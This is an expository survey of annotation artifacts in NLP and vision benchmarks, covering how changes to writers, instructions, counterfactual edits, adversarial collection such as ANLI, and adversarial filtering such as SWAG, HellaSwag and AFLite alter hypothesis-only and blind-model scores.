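Some benchmark builders now publish most of the information needed to interpret a score. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) introduces a Hebrew inference benchmark and compares its hypothesis-only score with those of other datasets. Every classifier was trained on 1,900 examples per label and tested on equal numbers of each label, so training set size and label imbalance can't explain the differences in score. People and two leading language models also answered the same 315 items.

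## Changing who writes the items and what they are asked to do

Benchmark builders can try to prevent artifacts by hiring different writers or changing the writing task. Such changes have usually weakened the artifacts without removing them. Experiments with these changes are also good evidence that the writing process causes artifacts, because researchers changed one part of the process and measured how the artifacts changed.

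### A few people write most of the items

Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice tests, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and OpenBookQA (science facts). Five people had written more than half of the questions in the multiple-choice tests. The researchers trained BERT with and without a code identifying each item's writer.

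| Dataset | Items | Writers | Written by the top five | BERT | BERT with writer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 22% | 82.9% | 84.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 70% | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 53% | 52.2% | 56.4% |

The code contains no information about science or logic, so it can help only if writers' habits are related to the right answers. The gain on CommonsenseQA is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two gains probably aren't. Models don't normally get such a code, but BERT could often identify an item's writer from the text. Its F1 scores for the five most productive CommonsenseQA writers were 0.76 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect. On MultiNLI, the scores were below 0.5.

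Geva and colleagues also tested BERT on writers it had not seen in training. For each of five groups of five less productive writers, they held out all the group's items and compared the results with random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for every group. On the other two datasets, it ranged from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher (CommonsenseQA) and from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher (MultiNLI).

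Some people may just write harder questions. To check, the researchers held out one productive writer at a time, then moved 10–30% of that person's items into the training set while keeping its size constant. This raised accuracy on the writer's other items by 10 to 20 points on CommonsenseQA and OpenBookQA, which would be surprising if the items were just difficult. Accuracy on MultiNLI hardly changed. The experiment doesn't separate style from topic, so BERT may have learned the writer's favourite topics as well as their style.

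Geva and colleagues recommend that the training and test sets contain items from different writers. With a random split, a model gets credit for learning the habits of particular writers, and its score overstates how well it would do on other people's items. But neither splitting by writer nor hiring more writers removes habits that most writers share, such as using "sleeping" in contradictions. SNLI had about 2,500 writers, yet its labels are easier to predict from the hypotheses alone than MultiNLI's are.

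### Examples in the instructions

The example about two dogs in SNLI's instructions probably influenced what workers wrote. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for the same effect in 14 other benchmarks, most of which test question answering. They found the most common wording in each benchmark's instruction examples and then counted how often it appeared in the finished data. On average, it appeared in 73% of the instruction examples and about 60% of the items. These are four of the benchmarks:

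| Benchmark | Wording | Instruction examples | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC-TACO (questions about duration) | "How long" | 100% | 88% |
| DROP | "How many" yards, points, years and so on | 70% | 63% |
| Quoref | "What is the name" and variants | 36% | 60% |
| HybridQA | "Which is", "Which was" and so on | 29% | 15% |

The match could have arisen without any influence from the examples, because "how long" is the obvious way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students to write questions from instructions with or without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they didn't. For "What is the name", the figures were 32% and 8%. So the examples had an effect, but "how long" was common even without them.

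Opening many questions with "how long" makes a benchmark narrower than its name suggests, though it isn't an annotation artifact in itself because the wording doesn't reveal the answer. Parmar and colleagues trained two sizes of the language model T5 on six of the benchmarks. The smaller averaged about 53 F1 on items with the common wording and 48 on the rest, while the larger averaged 54.8 and 53.4. A model can do much worse on other wordings if its training data contains only the common one. On DROP, a model trained only on "how many" questions scored 75.7 F1 on such questions and 31.8 on the others. After training on all of DROP, it scored 76.0 and 78.9.

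They suggest showing each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, but they didn't test this. Simply adding more examples may not be enough. In some benchmarks with relatively long lists of examples, including Quoref, workers used the common wording even more often than it appeared in the instructions.

### Other ways to write an inference pair

Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, compared the standard MultiNLI task with four alternatives:

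- **Paragraph:** the premise is a whole paragraph instead of a sentence.
- **Edit the premise:** the three answer boxes already contain the premise, and the writer changes it to fit each label.
- **Edit another sentence:** the boxes contain a similar sentence from Wikipedia.
- **Contrast:** the writer sees two similar premises and writes one sentence that is true only of the first and one that is false only of the first.

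Professional annotators, about ten for each task, wrote 8,500 training items with each method. The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy on new items of the same kind and, in the last column, its average score on the SuperGLUE language tasks when it trained on the inference items first. It averaged 67.3 on SuperGLUE without that step.

| Writing task | Hypothesis only | Whole item | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
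| Standard | 57.9% | 84.8% | 72.2 |
| Paragraph | 48.3% | 78.3% | 70.3 |
| Edit the premise | 40.4% | 82.9% | 69.6 |
| Edit another sentence | 45.1% | 82.5% | 70.3 |
| Contrast (two labels) | 56.9% | 91.6% | 69.2 |

Having writers edit the premise cut the advantage over guessing that models got from the hypothesis alone from about 25 percentage points to 7, while accuracy on whole items hardly fell. Guessing is right about a third of the time, or half the time on the contrast task. In the standard data, 231 of the 255 uses of "never" were in contradictions, but in the edited data no negation word was among the strongest cues. Some of the improvement may have come from feedback, because many annotators worked on several of the tasks and had received more advice by the later ones.

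When workers edited story endings for the Story Cloze Test, the cues hardly weakened. The difference may be that those workers edited only the wrong endings, whereas here the writers edited a sentence for every label, so signs of editing don't point to any one label.

All four alternatives produced worse training data than the standard task, and none saved time, even when the boxes already contained text. Bowman and colleagues conclude that artifacts are a tolerable side effect of letting people write training data freely, but that the new methods might be useful for test sets, where value as training data doesn't matter.

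*Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* describes a method in which workers chose labels but wrote nothing. A program paired similar sentences from news or Wikipedia, or English Wikipedia sentences with translations of matching foreign ones. The same budget paid for about twice as many pairs as when workers wrote the hypotheses. Word overlap replaced negation as a strong cue to the label. In the news pairs, the two sentences shared 47% of their distinct words on average when the label was entailment and 22–23% otherwise, compared with 24% and 18% when workers wrote the hypotheses. This is probably because one existing sentence rarely entails another unless the two are nearly the same. RoBERTa averaged 49–54% on nine test sets after training on the automatic pairs, and 54–57% after training on the written ones.

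### Linguists who keep changing the rules

Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, changed the task every week during collection, whereas the experiments described so far kept it fixed. They divided about 100 crowd workers into three groups, each of which wrote 3,500 inference items a week for five weeks. One group did the standard task. For the other two, linguists studied each week's items and banned the five to seven words that most strongly indicated each label. They also offered small bonuses for challenges, such as writing a hypothesis that used none of the premise's content words. One of these two groups could also chat with the linguists.

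Hypothesis-only accuracy was lower for both groups with linguists, and the gap widened over the five weeks, but accuracy stayed above chance for all groups. The items from the groups with linguists were also harder for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, which scored 87% on the standard group's items, 82% on those from the group with linguists and 84% on those from the group that could also chat. But training on the new items didn't improve scores on other inference datasets.

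With the linguists' time counted at $40 an hour, their involvement raised the cost per item by 31%, from about 38 to 50 cents. The chat raised it to 60 cents with no measurable benefit. Either approach is inexpensive for a test set of a few thousand items.

### Edits that change the label

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) tried to repair existing data instead of collecting it differently. They gave crowd workers labelled items and asked them to make only the changes needed for a different label. In one SNLI item, the premise describes an older man with glasses raising his eyebrows, and the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" contradicts it. Workers changed the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" for entailment and "The man wears bifocals" for neutral.

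Other workers edited the premise and left the hypothesis unchanged. Each original pair therefore became a set of five: the original, two with a new hypothesis and two with a new premise. The original and the two with a new premise share a hypothesis but have different labels, much as VQA v2's balanced pairs share a question but have different answers.

A hypothesis-only network trained on 8,300 of these pairs scored 44.0% on ordinary SNLI items. One trained on 8,300 ordinary hypotheses scored 60.2%, so the edits lowered the score by about 16 points. Kaushik and colleagues report a larger drop, from 69.0%, but their comparison is with a network trained on about 500,000 SNLI hypotheses, so the difference is partly due to the amount of data.

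The researchers also had workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews. In the original reviews, "horror" signaled a negative opinion. Workers had no reason to change a film's genre, so the word appeared with both labels after the edits and stopped being a cue. BERT trained on a mix of 3,400 original and edited reviews scored 3.6 to 5.1 points higher on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp posts than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews.

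The method was less successful for inference. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on the 8,300 original and edited pairs. It did no better on MultiNLI than a model trained on 8,300 unedited SNLI pairs, and it did worse when every hypothesis ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". Small edits also add little variety, and the augmented set had 29% fewer distinct four-word sequences than the unedited one.

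Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. A worker can contradict "The two children are eating" by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If workers always change the verb, the number stays the same while the label changes, so a model learns that numbers don't matter.

A simplified version of their mathematical model shows why. Code the two labels as *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, and let *x* be a legitimate clue whose average is *μ* for one label and −*μ* for the other. In the original data, the average of *xy* is *μ*. If workers change the label but leave *x* alone, the average of *xy* in the edited copies is −*μ*. With equal numbers of originals and copies,

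$$E[xy] = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0$$

Every clue that workers leave unchanged now looks unrelated to the label. This is the right result for "horror", but it also happens to good clues.

Joshi and He found this effect in real data. RoBERTa got 55.0% of the items with edited negations right when trained on edits that only inserted words, and 69.3% when trained on the same number of ordinary SNLI items. The model did better on MultiNLI as they included more kinds of edit in the training data.

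The edits also left new artifacts. Hypotheses with a negation were contradictions even more often in the edited data than in the original. Editing the premise balances the labels for a given hypothesis, but editing the hypothesis is another writing task, and annotators have their own habits in how they do it.

One response is to make larger edits. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) had a language model rewrite film reviews more freely, and in some tests its rewrites were better training data than people's small edits.

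### Writing against a model

If a model has learned the usual cues, people can look for items on which those cues fail. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, built a dataset (ANLI) this way, in three rounds:

1. A crowd worker received a short passage and a label, and wrote a hypothesis to fit the label.
2. A model guessed the label, and the worker saw its probabilities.
3. If the model was right, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones.
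4. If the model was wrong, other workers checked the label.
5. After each round, the researchers added the new items to the training data and trained a stronger model for the next round.

One passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The passage entails this statement, but the model labeled it neutral. The test sets contain only items that fooled the model and passed the check.

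Workers wrote the first round of ANLI to fool BERT and the other two to fool groups of RoBERTa models. Each model in the table was trained on SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet is another pretrained network of the time. Random guessing scores 33.3%.

| Test set | Written against | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | BERT | 57.4% | 67.6% | 73.8% | 49.7% |
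| Round 2 | RoBERTa | 48.3% | 50.7% | 48.9% | 46.3% |
| Round 3 | RoBERTa | 43.5% | 48.3% | 44.4% | 42.8% |

The old cues no longer worked on the three ANLI rounds, where a hypothesis-only RoBERTa trained on just SNLI and MultiNLI scored 29–33%. But when its training data included ANLI, it scored 43–50%, so the new hypotheses contain patterns of their own. Nie and colleagues describe these scores as poor. They are lower than the 60% on MultiNLI, but still 9 to 16 points above chance.

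In rounds 2 and 3 of ANLI, giving RoBERTa the passage raised its score by less than three points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the items. Another reason is that the workers had selected items that RoBERTa got wrong. RoBERTa beat XLNet by six points on the round written against BERT, but trailed it by two and four points on the rounds written against RoBERTa itself. The test is therefore biased against the model that the workers were trying to fool, and probably against similar models. Huang and colleagues avoided ANLI for this reason, and Bowman and colleagues added XLNet to their comparison partly to reduce the problem. Nie and colleagues point out that workers could write against a more varied group of models.

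ANLI follows the advice about splitting by writer, since some workers' items appear only in the test sets. Before training on any ANLI data, BERT and RoBERTa scored about the same on these items as on the full test set. After training on all three rounds, they scored 4 to 5 points lower on these items than on the full set. Nie and colleagues call the difference negligible, but the models had probably learned some habits of the people who wrote the training items.

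### When a model writes the items

Having a language model write a whole dataset is an extreme version of having a few people write most of the items. When language models did the same task as SNLI's workers, their hypotheses alone were enough to predict the label even more often than the workers' were.

Using a different model to write the test items may not help much. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on SNLI's, which suggests that the models produce similar artifacts.

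The format of the items probably matters too. A text-only model could answer most of the multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o wrote about chest X-rays, but small models without the images could rarely answer the questions that Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote, which had no answer options. Gemini didn't have to invent wrong answers, so models couldn't use differences in style to tell right answers from wrong ones.

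## Filtering out the items that a baseline can guess

In adversarial filtering, benchmark builders use a model to find the items it can guess, then delete or replace them, instead of changing how people write items. Recent versions include Audit-Prune, which repairs TruthfulQA, and B-Clean, which repairs image benchmarks. The main advantage is that nobody has to know in advance what the artifacts are. Filtering reliably makes a test harder for the model that does it, but a stronger model can often still guess many of the remaining items.

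### SWAG: replacing the endings that a classifier spots

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built the *SWAG* test from pairs of consecutive video captions. Each question gives the first caption and the start of the second, and the system must choose how the second ends. In one question, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. In one wrong ending, she is in the crowd, watching the dancers.

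A language model wrote 1,023 possible wrong endings for each question, and the filter chose among them:

1. Give each question nine of the machine-written endings.
2. Split the questions at random into 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the first part to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
4. In the second part, find machine-written endings that the classifier rates below the real one. Replace up to two per question with unused endings that it rates higher.
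5. Return to step 2 with a new random split, and stop when the classifier's accuracy no longer falls.

The classifier combined four models of style, based on features such as length, word choice and the order of common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then compared each real ending with five of the surviving machine-written ones, because some of those also made sense. They ranked the real ending first or second 74% of the time, and in those cases the researchers kept it as the right answer.

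SWAG has 113,000 questions. Given only the endings, fastText, the simple classifier that scored 67% on SNLI's hypotheses, scored 29%, where chance is 25%. But a stronger network scored about 43% from the endings alone. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artifacts probably remained, since their filter used only stylistic features.

### Why BERT solved SWAG, and what HellaSwag changed

BERT soon scored 86.7% on SWAG, close to the human score of 88%. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found in *HellaSwag* that BERT still scored 74.8% without the context. When they also shuffled the words in each ending, BERT scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

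To find out why the filter had failed, they ran it again with BERT as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. On endings from GPT, OpenAI's 2018 language model, it fell below 30%. The filter can only select from the endings a language model has generated, and the older model had generated too few that BERT misclassified as real.

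HellaSwag used GPT to write the wrong endings and the larger version of BERT to filter them. It also added passages from WikiHow, a site of how-to articles.

| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Writer of the wrong endings | Small language model | GPT |
| Filter | Four models of style | BERT-Large |
| Questions | 113,000 | 70,000 |
| Best model at release | 59.2% | 47.3% |
| People | 88% | 95.6% |

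The method works only when people can spot wrong endings that the filter misses. With two-sentence WikiHow endings, people scored 93.5% straight after filtering, while BERT scored 41.1%. With the shorter video captions, people scored only 60%, because the filter had also picked sensible endings. Workers replaced those endings over several rounds until people's accuracy reached 94%.

People still wrote the right endings and a model still wrote the wrong ones, so the two can differ in ways that only a stronger model than the one used for filtering detects. Zellers and colleagues simulated this by filtering the WikiHow questions with the smaller version of BERT, and the larger version then scored 63%. Chandak and colleagues later trained a model on HellaSwag's options alone, and it scored 87%.

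Zellers and colleagues expected future models to solve HellaSwag, perhaps by exploiting spurious patterns. They proposed using better models to build a new version whenever that happened. But better language models write more sensible endings, so people can confidently call fewer of them wrong.

### AFLite: deleting the most predictable items

*WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses a filter, AFLite, that only deletes items, and it avoids machine-written text. The filter is applied to sentences modelled on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of 273 expert-written problems that come in pairs, or twins. For example, "it" refers to the trophy in "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large", but to the suitcase if "large" is changed to "small".

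Crowd workers wrote about 38,000 such pairs, and other workers' checks left 53,000 valid sentences. The researchers used 6,000 of these to train RoBERTa, which then turned each of the other 47,000 into a list of numbers. AFLite worked on those numbers:

1. Pick 10,000 items at random and train a simple linear classifier to predict whether the first or second option is right.
2. Use it to predict the answers to all the other items.
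3. Do this 64 times with different random selections.
4. Score each item by the share of its predictions that were right.
5. Delete the 500 items with the highest scores, provided that they score at least 0.75.
6. Start again with the remaining items, and stop when fewer than 500 reach 0.75.

At the start, each item is in the training selection in roughly 14 of the 64 runs, so it gets about 50 predictions from the other runs. If 40 of the 50 are right, its score is 0.8 and AFLite may delete it. Classifiers never predict items they were trained on, so a high score means that other items contain the same pattern.

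AFLite left 12,282 items. On the test portion, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. Given only the words around the gap, RoBERTa scored 50.0%, which is chance. After training on WinoGrande, RoBERTa scored 90.1% on the original 273 problems. Later models narrowed the gap with people. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) reports 91.2% for UNICORN, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists GPT-4 at 87.5%.

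### What AFLite did to SNLI

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI with filters of different strengths. They trained RoBERTa on each filtered version and tested it on held-out items from the same version.

| Filter | Training items | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 550,000 | 92.6% | 72.0% | 88.1% |
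| None (random sample) | 92,000 | 88.3% | 70.4% | 88.1% |
| ESIM | 138,000 | 78.9% | 53.6% | 82.3% |
| BERT | 109,000 | 71.4% | 49.5% | 80.3% |
| RoBERTa | 92,000 | 62.6% | 48.5% | 77.8% |

The random sample shows that less training data explains only about four points of RoBERTa's 30-point drop. RoBERTa scored 62.6% after repeated filtering, but 72.1% when the researchers deleted the same number of items in one pass with a single model.

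On SNLI, filtering with a weaker model largely protected against a stronger one. The ESIM filter cut RoBERTa's hypothesis-only score by 18 points, and using RoBERTa as its own filter cut it by only five more. This is plausible because many of SNLI's cues are words that even simple models can use. The remaining score of 48.5% is hard to interpret, because the filtered data contains many more neutral items and Le Bras and colleagues don't report the new majority baseline.

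Filtering also improved SNLI as training data. In a separate experiment with a milder filter, RoBERTa got 46.3% of HANS's non-entailed subsequence pairs right after training on 182,000 filtered items. It got 28.2% right after training on all of SNLI and 19.6% after training on 182,000 items chosen at random.

### Training on the test set to find its patterns

Many newer benchmarks have no training set, so builders can't train a partial-input baseline in the usual way. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, propose the Test-set Stress-Test for image and video benchmarks:

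1. Divide the test questions into five parts.
2. Train a language model on the text and answers of four parts, without the images.
3. Have the model answer the fifth part.
4. Repeat with a fresh model for each part, so that no model answers a question it trained on.

The result is a blind accuracy for the whole test and a bias score for each question, which is the probability the model gave to the right answer. The table compares Qwen2.5-7B's blind accuracy before and after this training.

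| Benchmark | Source of the questions | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | Templates | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 |
| VSI-Bench | Templates | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 |
| MMMU | People or language models | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 |
| Video-MME | People or language models | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 |

The model's gains on the templated tests come partly from learning which answers are common. Before training, it scored below the majority baseline, which is 43.1% on CV-Bench and 34.0% on VSI-Bench. The trained model still beats that baseline by a large margin, about 30 points on CV-Bench and 22 on VSI-Bench.

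A simpler classifier with hand-made features helped explain the scores. In CV-Bench's questions about depth, "keyboard" was the right answer whenever it was an option. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order in which objects appear in a video, whenever the right answer included a clock, the clock came fourth. In VSI-Bench's questions about object size, every dishwasher measured about 90 cm. Real dishwashers are about that size, but Brown and colleagues count anything that makes the visual input unnecessary as a shortcut in a test of vision.

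Iterative Bias Pruning, the method used to clean VSI-Bench, deletes a small batch of the questions with high bias scores, recalculates the scores and repeats. It cut the test from 3,056 questions to 2,119. The result was checked with a different model, LLaVA-Video-7B, before and after it was trained on 10,000 similar questions.

| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Pruned, with video | Pruned, blind |
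|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |

On the original test, training raised the model's score by 18.8 points without the video and 20.4 points with it, so the model had mostly learned to guess. On the pruned test, the gains were 11.7 and 17.4 points. The pruned test is better at detecting improvements in vision, but a model can still achieve about two thirds of the training gain when it can't see the video.

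### A judges' exam that one model could no longer guess

On SNLI, even a weak filter made the hypotheses much less useful to a stronger model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) reports a worse result on 11,990 four-option questions from Ukraine's official exam for appeal court judges.

He showed Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, only the options of each question, in eight random orders. It chose the right answer 38.3% of the time. It got 1,419 questions right all eight times, compared with about 0.2 expected by chance. He deleted every question it got right at least five times, along with a few for which it didn't give enough usable answers, which left 8,128 questions.

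Haiku scored 20.4% on those without the questions, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, scored 51.5%.

A model can beat 25% without reading anything if it favours one position and the right answer is often there. In the filtered set, the right answer is A in 29.0% of the questions. Ovcharov therefore calculated what each model's habit alone would earn:

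$$\text{habit} = \sum_{j} q_j\, g_j$$

Here *q<sub>j</sub>* is how often the model picks position *j*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is how often the right answer is there. Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, so its position preference alone would give it a score of 28.7%. Its actual score was 29.2%, which means it got almost nothing from the content of the options.

| Model | Options only | Habit | Difference (points) |
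|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3% | 25.3% | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9% | 24.4% | +10.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4% | 24.3% | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | +0.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 20.4% | 24.7% | −4.3 |

Ovcharov also ran a second control that doesn't need such an estimate, putting the right answer to 400 of the questions in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choices don't depend on the content of the options, its four accuracies must add up to 100%, however strongly it favours one position. GPT-5.6's added up to 201%, an average of about 50%. Sonnet's ranged from 12% with the answer at A to 65% with it at D, but they added up to 143%, so it had both a strong position bias and some ability to recognise the answer.

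The filter found questions that other models could also guess. On a sample of 200 deleted questions, eleven of twelve other models scored between 52% and 79% from the options alone. But the filter missed many questions that only the strongest models could guess.

These models may be using legal knowledge instead of artifacts. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The right option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one has "various" in place of "minor". Someone who knows the civil code could recognise the true statement without the question. Ovcharov found no sign that the models were recalling the published exam, but he has no scores from lawyers who saw only the options. Filtering with a weak model therefore doesn't ensure that a strong model needs the questions, but the result doesn't measure how much of GPT-5.6's score comes from the way the examiners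 wrote the options.

The format of the options can prevent the problem. In a set of 1,655 questions from Swiss law exams, the options refer only to numbered statements in the question, as in "i and iii". Without the questions, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet both scored 22.8%.

### Sound items that the filter deletes

A filter that deletes predictable items also deletes some that are predictable because they are easy. In one pair that AFLite removed from SNLI, the premise describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, and the hypothesis is "A man smiles". In one that it kept, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis "A man giving a speech" is labelled neutral, which many readers would dispute. People's accuracy fell by ten points on the filtered data, so the filtered data probably contain a larger share of ambiguous or mislabelled items. Le Bras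 and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples.

In WinoGrande, Sakaguchi and colleagues describe a pattern that AFLite detected, in which the tone of a sentence points to the answer. In one example, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks because he finds them dull. A model could match "ignored" with "dull" because both are negative, but people also use the knowledge that animals ignore dull things.

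RoBERTa's training results also suggest that the deleted items were useful. It scored at chance on the filtered test after training on the 9,248 filtered training items, but 74.7% after training on 10,234 items drawn at random from the filtered and deleted items together. If RoBERTa had learned only artifacts from the deleted items, and the test no longer contained those artifacts, the items shouldn't have helped this much. Either it also learned something legitimate from them, or the test still contains some of the artifacts.

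### New patterns that deletion leaves behind

Deleting items can also reverse a cue. In the invented collection of 300 hypotheses, 24 of the 30 negated ones were contradictions, and the other six were split evenly between the other two labels. Deleting 21 of those contradictions would leave three negated hypotheses for each label, and negation would no longer indicate the label. Deleting all 24 would make negation a sign that the hypothesis is not a contradiction.

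Ovcharov's filter used a fixed set of Haiku's answers, so it kept deleting questions that Haiku got right and pushed Haiku's score below chance. AFLite and Iterative Bias Pruning reduce this risk by retraining their models after each batch of deletions.

Ovcharov also tried replacing the wrong options with right answers from other questions. Sonnet's score without the questions fell from 38.6% to 16.8%. He calls the new version just as exploitable, because someone could avoid whatever Sonnet picks. That seems exaggerated, since guessing among the other three options would score only about 28%.

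In WinoGrande, filtering removed one twin from many of the pairs. Intact pairs guard against shortcuts, as the balanced pairs in VQA v2 do. Sakaguchi and colleagues say about a third of the items in the filtered set have no twin, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* puts the share at slightly more than half and adds that many of the items aren't true Winograd schemas.

### Tests that are harder for the filter than for its rivals

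Like ANLI, a filtered test may underrate the model used to build it and similar models. On the sample of deleted exam questions, with the questions shown, Haiku scored 80.5% and Amazon's Nova Pro 73.9%. On the kept questions, they scored 57.5% and 58.0%. With samples of 200 and 400 questions, chance could explain some of the change in the gap between the models, but the change is in the expected direction.

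The penalty to the model used for filtering doesn't always change the ranking. HellaSwag used BERT-Large to filter its items, and BERT-Large still scored highest, probably because the other models of the time were much weaker.

The choice of filter also affects which items survive. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that AFLite's first round deleted more than half of the dataset in most cases, and tended to delete more with stronger models. Two benchmarks that start with the same items may therefore differ a lot if they are filtered with different models.

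Ovcharov recommends filtering with several models from different companies and accepting a smaller test. He didn't try this, but his results allow a rough estimate of how small the test would be. If GPT-5.6 recognises some answers and guesses the rest at random, it must recognise about 35% of them to score 51.5%. Deleting those as well would leave about 5,300 of the original 11,990 questions. Bowman and Dahl would rather fix a benchmark's faults directly and keep an ordinary test set than select the items a model gets wrong.
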